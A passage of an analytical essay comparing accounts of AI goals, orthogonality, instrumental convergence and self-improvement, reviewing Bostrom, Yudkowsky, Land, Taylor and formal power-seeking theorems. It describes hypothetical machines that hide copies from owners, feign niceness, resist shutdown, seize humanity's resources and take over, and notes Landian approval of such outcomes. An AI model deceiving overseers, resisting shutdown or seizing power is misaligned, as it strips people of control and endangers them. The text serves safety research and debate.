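Some moral realists, who believe that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, reject orthogonality for another reason. They argue that a superintelligent machine would have to master mathematics, whose truths also seem to be unobservable. They see no reason why it could discover those truths but not that happiness is worth more than paperclips. Once a fully rational machine knew this, they argue, it would act on it.

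The argument requires that moral truths exist, that intelligence is enough to find them, and that finding them changes what the machine does. Someone who thinks each step is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before, should give the conclusion a probability of about 34 per cent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly attack the last step, but the second is also doubtful. Mathematicians can often expose a mistake by deriving a contradiction from it, but Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays need not contradict himself. Parfit also specified that the man had no false beliefs about pain, time or his own identity. If he is irrational, the cause is neither missing information nor a logical error, so more intelligence in Bostrom's sense might not cure him.

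Armstrong thinks the argument gets much of its appeal from its wording. The claim that all rational beings would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds absurd when reworded to say that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. A realist could fairly reply that rationality involves more than efficiency. But engineers might then build a machine efficient enough to be dangerous without being rational in the realist's sense.

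Moral realism of this kind satisfies Taylor's definition of diagonality as well as Land's position does, since it also predicts that final goals will converge as intelligence increases. But the realist expects machines to converge on what is good, while Land expects them to converge on intelligence. Proving that all advanced minds end up with the same goal would therefore not prove Land's claim that the goal is intelligence.

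## What each account predicts about future systems

A machine that pursued intelligence for its own sake would be evidence for Land's view only if it had started with a different goal. If the orthogonality thesis is true, engineers could build a machine to pursue intelligence from the beginning, just as they could build one to make paperclips. A fair test of the two positions starts with a machine that has some other goal and examines whether it keeps that goal as it becomes more capable.

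Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine will do. If its designers are competent, they can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If it was copied from a person's brain, it may keep that person's motives. Someone who knows nothing about its goal can still consider which means would help with almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom think a machine's initial goal remains useful for predicting what it will eventually do. Yudkowsky thinks its goals become useful for prediction once it has finished reflecting on them. Land thinks they are almost useless for predicting its distant future, and Taylor thinks they help, but not enough to identify the outcome.

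| | What happens to the original goal? | Does self-improvement stop? | What does it do without rivals? | Does it accept an upgrade that may alter its values? | What becomes of humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom | It lasts, apart from special cases such as bargains | Yes, when more would no longer help the goal | Expands through space and uses what it gathers for the goal | Only if the expected benefit to its present goal outweighs the risk | They are resources and possible threats, unless its goals or situation protect them |
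| Yudkowsky | In a trained AI, drives shift during reflection and then settle | Yes, for the same reason | Turns all the matter it can reach into whatever it wants | As above, after looking for a safer upgrade | They die, if developers use anything like current methods |
| Land and his followers | Intelligence replaces it | Only if physics prevents more | Goes on improving itself | Yes, even at high risk | They lose control and probably die |
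| Taylor | It changes along with the machine's concepts | The thesis does not settle this | Depends on what its values have become | Large gains in intelligence nearly always alter values somewhat | Uncertain, but they have little influence over the distant future |

Taylor has said little about some of these questions, so parts of her row are inferences from the obliqueness thesis.

### The paperclip maker from start to finish

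Suppose a company puts a capable machine in charge of a factory, and the machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It writes itself a faster planning program, then buys computers, studies physics and hides copies of itself where its owners can't delete them. In a summary of Bostrom's scenario among kottke.org's *posts about Superintelligence*, the machine improves itself and resists every attempt to divert it, until it begins to transform the Earth and then parts of space.

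Up to this point, all the writers in the table could be describing the same machine, and it might be pleasant to work with. On Arbital, Yudkowsky lists pretending to be nice "for now" as one strategy for a paperclip maker, and a machine that had lost interest in paperclips would have the same reason to pretend.

The resource-gathering stage could last a very long time. Bostrom points out that the accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying distant matter permanently out of reach, so a patient paperclip maker has a reason to send out probes first and do most of its manufacturing later. At half the speed of light, the probes would take about 150,000 years to get from Earth to the far side of the Milky Way.

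Taylor thinks that even a machine with humane values would share most of a paperclip maker's early priorities, such as collecting the Sun's energy and settling the galaxy, and that their differences might matter only after millions of years. That seems wrong, because whether the machine let people live would matter much sooner. The claim is more plausible as a comparison between a paperclip maker and the machine Land describes, because neither has any lasting use for humans.

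On Omohundro's and Bostrom's account, the machine switches from improving itself to making paperclips when further improvement would reduce the total number of paperclips. It still needs factories, repairs and defences, so it keeps much of its intelligence for as long as that is useful. In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips*, the player acts as the machine and can end the game by breaking up its processors and memory to make the last few paperclips, which Land's machine would never do.

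Yudkowsky would expect the same ending for a machine that really wanted paperclips, but he doubts that current methods would produce one. The company would more likely get a machine with a tangle of drives that shifted as it became more capable. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that developers might succeed in giving an AI some vaguely humane goals, then lose that progress in an afternoon when the AI reflected on those goals and decided it preferred others. Once its goals settled, the AI might fill the galaxy with something nobody at the company had thought of.

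In Land's version, the machine examines its desire for paperclips as it does everything else, and eventually stops treating paperclips as its purpose. It turns matter into computers and uses them to design better computers. It never reaches a point where it has enough intelligence and can start on something else.

Land and Bostrom disagree most clearly about a machine that has defeated all its rivals. Bostrom notes that such a machine would lose one common reason to develop technology, the fear of falling behind in an arms race. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the Landian writer lumpenspace accepts that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and prevent any further change, and calls this the strongest objection to the Landian view. Lumpenspace replies that staying in charge would be extremely difficult. The machine would have to keep thinking, because it would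 need to repair itself, run a solar system, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully imagine.

Ruling a galaxy may well be difficult enough to give a paperclip maker a reason to stay intelligent, but it would do so to protect its paperclips, and the difficulty would give it no reason to stop caring about them. Bostrom expects such a machine to spend more than a planet's worth of resources on projects such as backups and defences.

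On Taylor's view, the machine has to keep deciding what still counts as a paperclip as it learns more physics. After many such decisions, it may be filling space with a pattern that nobody from the original factory would recognise as a paperclip. An identical machine that learned the same things in a different order might be filling its region with something else.

### Why ordinary behaviour is weak evidence

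Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of landing on a distant planet and finding a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. You would guess that somebody had built it for a purpose, because good conductors are useful for so many purposes. For the same reason, you couldn't tell whether the builders wanted cars or computers.

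Someone watching a machine collect resources and avoid shutdown is in a similar position. To put invented numbers on it, suppose Yudkowsky's view implies a 95 per cent chance that a certain system will resist being switched off, and Land's implies 90 per cent. The system resists. A person who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

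Ten independent cases would raise this probability to only about 63 per cent, and ten incidents involving similar systems would hardly be independent. Suppose instead that a system has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single test under one view and a 20 per cent chance under the other. A pass would raise the first view's probability from 50 to 80 per cent, more than all ten cases would.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. If helping people were the best way to get more digits, it would help them until it predicted that destroying them would yield more.

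We also can't learn what an AI wants simply by asking it. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it would like a deeper understanding of context over time, including earlier conversations. They put little weight on this answer because chatbots will also say they are hungry.

### Making the machine choose

A better test would make the machine choose between its goal and its intelligence. Suppose someone offers the paperclip maker an intelligence upgrade that would triple its output but has an 80 per cent chance of replacing its goal, in which case it would make no paperclips. Its expected output would fall to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times the present level. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky would expect it to refuse, while Land would expect a sufficiently advanced machine to accept. The predictions differ only when the risk is above two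 thirds, because below that the upgrade would raise expected output and all four would expect the machine to accept.

One could also offer the machine a great many paperclips in return for a permanent loss of intelligence, which Land's machine would refuse.

These tests would be difficult to carry out because the experimenters would have to know beforehand what the machine wanted, and the machine would have to believe them. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might think it quite likely that it was in a simulation run by another superintelligence. It might then choose whatever it thought the other superintelligence wanted to see.

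Bostrom's account could explain even a sincere choice to accept the risky upgrade. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become somebody who cares about another person in that way. If so, they are changing their values because their present values favour it.

A machine's refusal would count against Land's account only if his defenders had said in advance how intelligent a machine must be before it accepts. Otherwise they could always answer that the machine that refused was not intelligent enough.

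### What would count against each view

Some of Land's defenders have tried to say what would change their minds. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace lists five observations:

1. Models keep the exact targets of their training through major changes in their basic concepts, even as they become more capable.
2. Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting toward a general expansion of their options.
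3. Agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.
4. Reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals, in people or in AIs.
5. A single dominant system locks in a simple goal before competition can affect it.

The list is useful but has no thresholds. One reader who found the general view plausible had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. In the first item, lumpenspace requires models to preserve their targets "perfectly", which is too strict. A machine whose idea of a paperclip had shifted slightly would fail that test, but the shift would hardly mean that it had come to value intelligence.

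The last item is a successful lock-in, which lumpenspace says would make the view "much less comforting", even if it remained true in the long run. A view that holds whatever the dominant system does is little help in predicting what that system will do. The third item tests lumpenspace's argument that competition favours systems that want intelligence for its own sake. That argument could fail even if individual machines changed their goals as Land expects.

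The first and fourth observations would also count against Taylor. If both turned out to be false, and reflection did change machines' goals, we would still not know whether it was moving those goals toward intelligence. For example, a machine whose goal changed from making paperclips to making staples after a year of reflection would offer little support for Land's account.

It would count against Omohundro and Bostrom if capable agents with long-term goals regularly passed up easy chances to gain resources or avoid shutdown, even though they understood how this would help them and nobody had trained them to hold back. It would also count against them if such agents often accepted upgrades that they expected to harm their goals, and none of the known exceptions explained it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of instrumental convergence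 fail to establish a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will seek power and disempower humanity. If the convergent drives turned out to be weak, that would also count against Yudkowsky and Land, since both rely on them.

Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality thesis would become doubtful if researchers built otherwise similar systems with different but equally difficult goals, and the systems with strange goals were consistently less capable. He separately forecasts that a superintelligence produced by current training methods would kill everyone. This would look less likely if AIs trained this way kept the motives their developers intended even after becoming able to rewrite themselves. No one would survive to confirm the forecast, but a superintelligence that came out of such training and left everyone alive would refute it.

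Taylor's view could fail in two ways. Machines with different goals might all come to want the same thing as they became more intelligent, or their goals might survive every change in their concepts. In principle, one experiment could test all these views about goals. Researchers would build several groups of machines, give each group a different goal, and let every machine learn from different evidence and improve itself:

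- If each group kept its own goal, this would favour Yudkowsky's view of goal preservation, along with Omohundro's and Bostrom's.
- If all the groups came to want intelligence for its own sake, it would favour Land.
- If machines that had started with the same goal drifted apart, it would favour Taylor.

The groups might also all become kind, which moral realists would take as evidence for their view. The experiment would be informative only if the machines were intelligent enough, and machines that intelligent might be unsafe to test.

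### Prediction and approval

According to Kritik Bakis, Land believes that superintelligence will kill everyone, and Yudkowsky expects the same if developers continue as they are. Yudkowsky wants to prevent this, while some of Land's followers in San Francisco are asking whether to bring it about as fast as possible.

One can accept either prediction without the attitude that usually goes with it. Someone who agreed with Land about where machines were heading could spend their life trying to stop people from building them. Yudkowsky stresses on Arbital that the orthogonality thesis is not an argument in favour of paperclips. It also implies that people could build a kind machine, which gives some grounds for hope.

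In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace does not promise that advanced machines will treat people well, and concedes that the exact values of present-day humans are fragile. But lumpenspace thinks a universe in which humans no longer matter much could still contain beauty, understanding and new kinds of thought. Yudkowsky could agree that such a future is possible and still think that almost none of the machines we are likely to build would produce it.

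The prediction and the approval are hard to separate if the winner decides what is good. When a reader asked what "value" meant, lumpenspace answered that a valuable universe has interesting things in it, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. If that agent were a paperclip maker that found nothing as interesting as paperclips, a galaxy full of paperclips would be valuable by this definition.

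## How far does instrumental convergence hold?

Proving Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis requires specifying which goals it covers, what the agent can do, and what counts as gaining power or resources. Researchers have made these choices differently, and much of their disagreement comes from the choices rather than the mathematics.

### Stripping a region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some require the agent to already have the right resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

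Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, so it gives every state of that region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action there a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to build them. They prove that if the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. An agent that cares about the region will still take them if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

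Their toy example is a universe made of bits, in which the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, and use that unit to turn a zero into a one. Suppose the agent's own region contains four zeros, and ours contains the pattern 0110, which we like as it is. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two bits and turn the other two into ones, for a score of 2. If it burns our four bits instead, it can turn all four of its zeros into ones, for a score of 4. If the agent also valued leaving our pattern alone at 1 point, it would still burn our bits, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If it valued that at 3 points, it would leave them alone, because 2 + 3 is more than 4.

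Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree with people who suggest that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because space contains so much more energy and matter than Earth. They argue that plentiful resources elsewhere are no reason to leave ours untouched. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and an agent that could harvest both the Earth and the asteroids would do so unless harvesting the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They expect such an agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

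Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The agent in their model takes our resources because it can use them and has almost no reason not to. An agent that could finish its task with what it already had would not meet the theorems' conditions. The model's agent also knows the result of every possible plan, which no real machine does.

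### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what we could predict about an agent if we knew its situation but not its goal. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

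Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three other final outcomes. Since we don't know its goal, we draw the reward for each outcome independently from the same distribution. Leaving ties aside, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100. This result doesn't require the agent to fear shutdown or value its own existence.

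Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the part it receives for being in s now. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state in which the agent can still choose has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

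The general theorem does not require independent rewards. If a goal gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the other three outcomes 4, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and another outcome gets it in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action over an alternative when the action wins in at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative does.

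These results assume that the agent is optimal and can observe everything relevant in a finite environment. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, so that the options the agent keeps by staying on include a copy of those it would have after shutdown. This condition is easy to satisfy when shutdown is a single state, but much harder when the agent compares two large, irregular sets of options. The results also assume that every rearrangement of a goal gets equal weight, although engineers choose goals deliberately.

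Instrumental convergence also depends on how much an agent values future rewards. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the shutdown state with the one state it would enter by staying on, and is equally likely to prefer either.

Even a patient, optimal agent may have no use for extra power. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where one route leads to three final destinations and the other leads to only two of them. The first route gives the agent more power, but for two thirds of goals it is a detour. Turner and colleagues also say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

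### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from the same ignorance about goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to redesign itself first, because that would delay the milk.

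Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we pick at random, and shows that in a single choice between two actions it is equally likely to prefer either. The shutdown example is different because the agent could choose again after staying on. If chance picked one of the three outcomes instead, a random agent would prefer staying on to shutdown only half the time. The advantage of staying on comes entirely from being able to choose later, and Gallow accepts that random agents are biased toward keeping such choices.

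They are also biased toward keeping their desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. It compares having *a* with new desires to the better of having *a* or *b* with its present desires. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires in two cases out of three. As in the shutdown example, the bias arises because changing its desires would take away a choice.

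In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue any of its goals. A reader on LessWrong answered that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by their own present values anyway, because humans roughly do the same. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot requires only that the robot judge the future this way.

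Gallow's third bias, toward actions that leave less to chance, appears when there are at least three options. Expected utility is an average, and an average of several random numbers tends to fall near the middle. An action with many possible results is therefore less likely to be the agent's favourite or least favourite. Suppose one action has a certain result and two others each have four equally likely results. If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it will choose the certain result about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

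Gallow finds no general bias toward survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. In a game of up to ten rounds, one plan begins with the safe option and ten begin with pulling the trigger, including a plan to play every round, which gives the agent about a 16 per cent chance of living. An agent equally likely to choose any of these plans would start by pulling the trigger ten times out of eleven, because risking its life keeps more choices open.

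The example works because the agent's random desires may be about anything, including whether it is alive. It is as likely to want a world in which it dies in the third round as one in which it never plays. Engineers would seldom have a reason to build such an agent. Clark (2026) replies to Gallow in *The Veto Variable* that we often don't need to assume anything about how goals are distributed. If a goal takes time and the agent must keep running to achieve it, an early shutdown makes success less likely. Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

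Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to survive, which is compatible with Gallow's result. The reason comes from wanting to win chess games, and we could not have inferred it just from knowing that the robot was intelligent and wanted something. A robot built to deliver one quart of milk would also avoid shutdown on the way home, but might be indifferent to it after the delivery.

One reader complained that Gallow never modelled any of the actions on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Gallow answered that the aim was to prove things about every decision an agent could face, not about one in particular. This generality limits what the results can predict, because someone who knows that an agent is running a factory on Earth, surrounded by people who might switch it off, can predict much more than someone who knows only that it has some desires and some decision to make.

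### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the idea of convergence without relying on the special features of earlier models. On his definition, an agent is powerful if it has a wide choice of how likely to make each possible outcome. Different ways of making "a wide choice" precise lead to stronger or weaker predictions about an agent with a random goal.

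| One position gives more power than another if, from it, the agent can | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| Do everything it could do from the other, and more | It is more likely to choose greater power, but not certain to |
| Push the probabilities further in every direction | It is certain to choose greater power |
| Do everything it could do from the other, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose greater power |
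| Push the probabilities further in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to choose greater power, but not certain to |

Under relabelling, a choice between tea and coffee gives an agent the same power as a choice between a red shirt and a blue one. Under the stricter definitions in the top two rows, more money or computing time might give an agent more power, because they make it better at almost anything it tries. Tarsney also argues that survival usually gives an agent more power than death, since a living agent could get roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow would object that the two worlds still differ, because the agent is alive in one and may care about that.

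Real choices rarely fit these definitions, because almost every action rules out some option that another would leave open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both compare every pair of positions and reliably predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. A "veto" lets it rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest will prefer the veto, because the boost would still leave a 1/12 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else will prefer the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. We can't say which gives more power until we know something about the agent's goals.

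This matters less if an agent has a good chance of becoming able to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An agent with nearly any goal would prefer that position to a weak one, and may accept large losses or risks to reach it. In a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life, Tarsney thinks we may learn rather little from instrumental convergence. Bostrom similarly expected an agent to value cognitive enhancement most when it could become the first superintelligence.

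An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not give way, which is probably true of a paperclip maximiser and the human race.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals but thinks that arguments for catastrophe need far more than this. He separates three claims that people often run together:

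1. Certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world. Establishing the third claim would require showing that AI systems would both want power and lack the concerns that restrain most people.

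A common informal argument is that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad replies that goals can be slightly wrong without being dangerous, as in an AI that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. He also discusses well-known failures. One agent, rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such cases are weak evidence about systems that have learned from texts on nearly every area of human life.

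He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This proves little, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a dangerous machine to do well in an ethics exam. We would learn more from what a system did when a harmful action would help it and it expected to get away with it.

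Thorstad's criticisms of the theorem by Turner and colleagues are more persuasive. He points out that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires a claim about disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save whales can save more of them if it stays on. Staying on gives it more power in the technical sense, but we can't conclude from this that it will harm anyone.

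He also proposes reversing the theorem's prediction by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep in various ways. If Dreamland contains nine possible final outcomes and staying in the world leads to three, a random agent will prefer Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. If we accept this conclusion, engineers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If we reject it because a sensible agent would see all this sheep-counting as much the same, we are no longer relying on the number of outcomes, so we can't conclude that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one outcome.

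Instead of counting every state, a defender can count only the differences that matter to the agent's goal. If the goal is to make paperclips, the states in Dreamland don't differ, because they all contain the same number of paperclips, while futures in the outside world may contain anything from none to trillions. This answers Thorstad's puzzle, but only by making an assumption about the agent's goal, and many goals would not make the outside world so attractive.

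Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements in which he does something terrible, without making him any more likely to do it.

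Later theorems partly answer this. In Clark's summary, Krakovna and Kramár assumed in 2023 that training leaves an agent with some goal consistent with its training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Many goals can fit everything that happened in training but differ on, for example, whether to accept shutdown halfway through a year-long project. The argument varies only the values that training left open, so it doesn't need to consider goals that training ruled out, such as robbing old ladies.

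Thorstad could reply that training narrows an AI's possible goals much more than this suggests. A child who has learned not to steal sweets does not usually need to be taught separately not to steal bicycles. An AI with a good grasp of morality might likewise apply it to new cases, which would make some of the goals consistent with its training far more likely than others. Researchers will have to study how AI systems generalise, since they cannot determine this by counting the possible goals.

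Tarsney gives instrumental convergence a more modest role in his reply to an earlier version of this case, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In his view, it shows only that agents tend to seek power by default, and the danger also depends on whether developers can reliably remove this tendency before releasing a system and whether the system is capable enough to do great harm. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

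This is a good answer to Thorstad's demand that the convergence thesis should by itself imply catastrophe. A superintelligent machine might also have a much better chance of success than a bank robber, and we know far less about what scruples it would have than we do about Thorstad's. But Tarsney's defence makes the case for catastrophe depend mostly on the other premises, and he says it is unclear how hard it will be to give AI systems suitable goals. Someone who thinks that ordinary training will instil strong scruples can accept all of Tarsney's theorems without expecting a catastrophe.

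### What follows for self-improvement

The main theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner et al. are about agents that already choose the best possible plan. Better thinking would not help such an agent, so these theorems cannot directly show that agents will try to become more intelligent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a crude way to represent computing power in their model, as resources that let an agent act more often than, say, once every hundred turns. By their theorem, the agent would strip a region it did not care about to get these resources if acting more often would raise its score by enough, but not if a few actions would achieve its goal. They suspect that agents with limited abilities would also have reasons to become more rational and to learn mathematical facts that are hard to compute, but their model does not cover this.

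Turner and colleagues come closest to modelling self-improvement in an appendix about an agent that does not yet know its environment. There are five possible final outcomes. If their rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 at first, when it acts at random. After some exploration, it knows how to reach three of the outcomes and can expect 3/4 by choosing the best of them. If it learned to reach all five, it could expect 5/6.

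Learning makes this agent better at pursuing goals in general, but the last improvement is worth only 1/12. To get it, the agent would have to find two particular actions among 10^(10^10) possible ones. Unless exploring used almost no resources, the agent would do better to settle for outcomes it already knew how to reach. Turner and colleagues do not include the resources that learning uses, so their calculation shows why an agent might start to improve itself but not when it would stop.

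Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as a way to get more information out of evidence that an agent already has. When such information is free, it can never reduce the agent's power, a result closely related to a theorem by I. J. Good. In the umbrella example, with a 30 per cent chance of rain, taking the umbrella was worth 8. A perfect forecast would let the person leave the umbrella at home on dry days and take it on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The forecast is worth having if getting it reduces utility by less than 1.4, and the same test applies to self-improvement.

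Gallow thinks that a random agent may even be biased against becoming more intelligent. It can't foresee what a more intelligent version of itself would choose, so an upgrade leaves more to chance. But an upgrade might also give it more choices later, which would bias it towards upgrading. Gallow noticed the same conflict in plans for seeking power and, in an online discussion of one such plan, had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

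Thorstad's distinctions apply here too. Even if greater intelligence is useful for most goals and many agents seek some of it, they may not want so much that they would turn the Earth into computers. People take evening classes, for example, without giving up everything else to learn.

None of this supports Land's claim that intelligence becomes the final goal. If we pick goals at random, we will occasionally get an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake, but we have no reason to expect one more often than an agent that wants paperclips. The theorems do not refute Land either, because, like Omohundro's argument, they assume an agent judges every option by its present goal. Tarsney also assumes the agent is certain this goal will not change.

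## Would an AI with goals choose to improve itself?

Omohundro's list of useful means includes both becoming more capable and keeping one's goals, and an AI may have to risk one to achieve the other. In his 2008 lecture, he called self-modification a "very sensitive and very important action", but he still expected his hypothetical chess robot to modify itself after careful study. He said self-improvement was "in some sense a force of nature" and that people already supported an $8 billion self-improvement industry.

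An AI that retrains itself might end up with different values. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would therefore have good reason not to.

### An AI's own alignment problem

Salib accepts the standard case for fearing advanced AI and applies it to an AI deciding whether to build a more capable one. Suppose an AI built to make paperclips creates a more capable system to collect the world's steel. It might not realize this was a mistake until the new system started dismantling the computers the first AI runs on.

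Giving the successor the same goal does not solve the problem if the original wants to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself. A successor with an exact copy of that goal would want to maximise its own output, and so would compete with the original. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common because training has to reward a system for what it does. A system rewarded whenever anybody in the world made a paperclip would learn very little.

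An AI may not want what its training rewarded. Suppose it was rewarded for making paperclips, made them by bending metal, and came to value bending. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would consider the metal wasted. The original can easily copy the rule that gave out the rewards, but its actual goal is spread across billions of parameters, and it may be no better at reading them than its designers are.

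Salib argues that whether the AI builds a separate successor or retrains itself makes no difference, because either way the AI judges the result by the goals it has when it decides. The short online essay *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes much the same argument.

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The model describes a "jungle" economy in which stronger agents take what weaker ones have. A paperclip AI enters this economy with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in doing so.

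A power specialist would use everything it could seize, including the paperclip AI's own resources, to become more powerful. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips instead of some, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research AIs, which find better ways to use what it already has and are too weak to seize its resources. A research AI won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. In this model, the paperclip AI has to trade for whatever it gets, and its existence leaves humans no worse off.

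Gans admits that the danger returns if an AI can increase its own power while keeping its original goal, and leaves open whether one could. Gans also seems to draw too sharp a line between research and power. An AI that invents a better mining robot for its owner has also invented a way to mine under a neighbour's land. Salib considers Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to argue without them.

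### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor |
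| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself as far as it can, without a pause |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it has learned to do both |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can, without a pause |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can, without a pause |

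"Align" here means making a successor share the AI's goals, which may not benefit people. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be more dangerous if it solved this problem, because it could become far more capable while keeping that goal.

Salib expects AIs to solve easier problems first, so he thinks they will recognize the risk before they can improve AI or solve alignment. He argues that anyone who has watched *Terminator 2* understands the risk, while few people can improve on the best existing AI and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he first made the argument, could explain the risk but was not much good at AI research. He also points out that few of the possible capable AIs are aligned, so anyone searching for an AI that is both will probably find many unaligned improvements first.

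If this is right, AIs will see the risk and hold off on improving themselves even after they learn how. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment before the AIs did.

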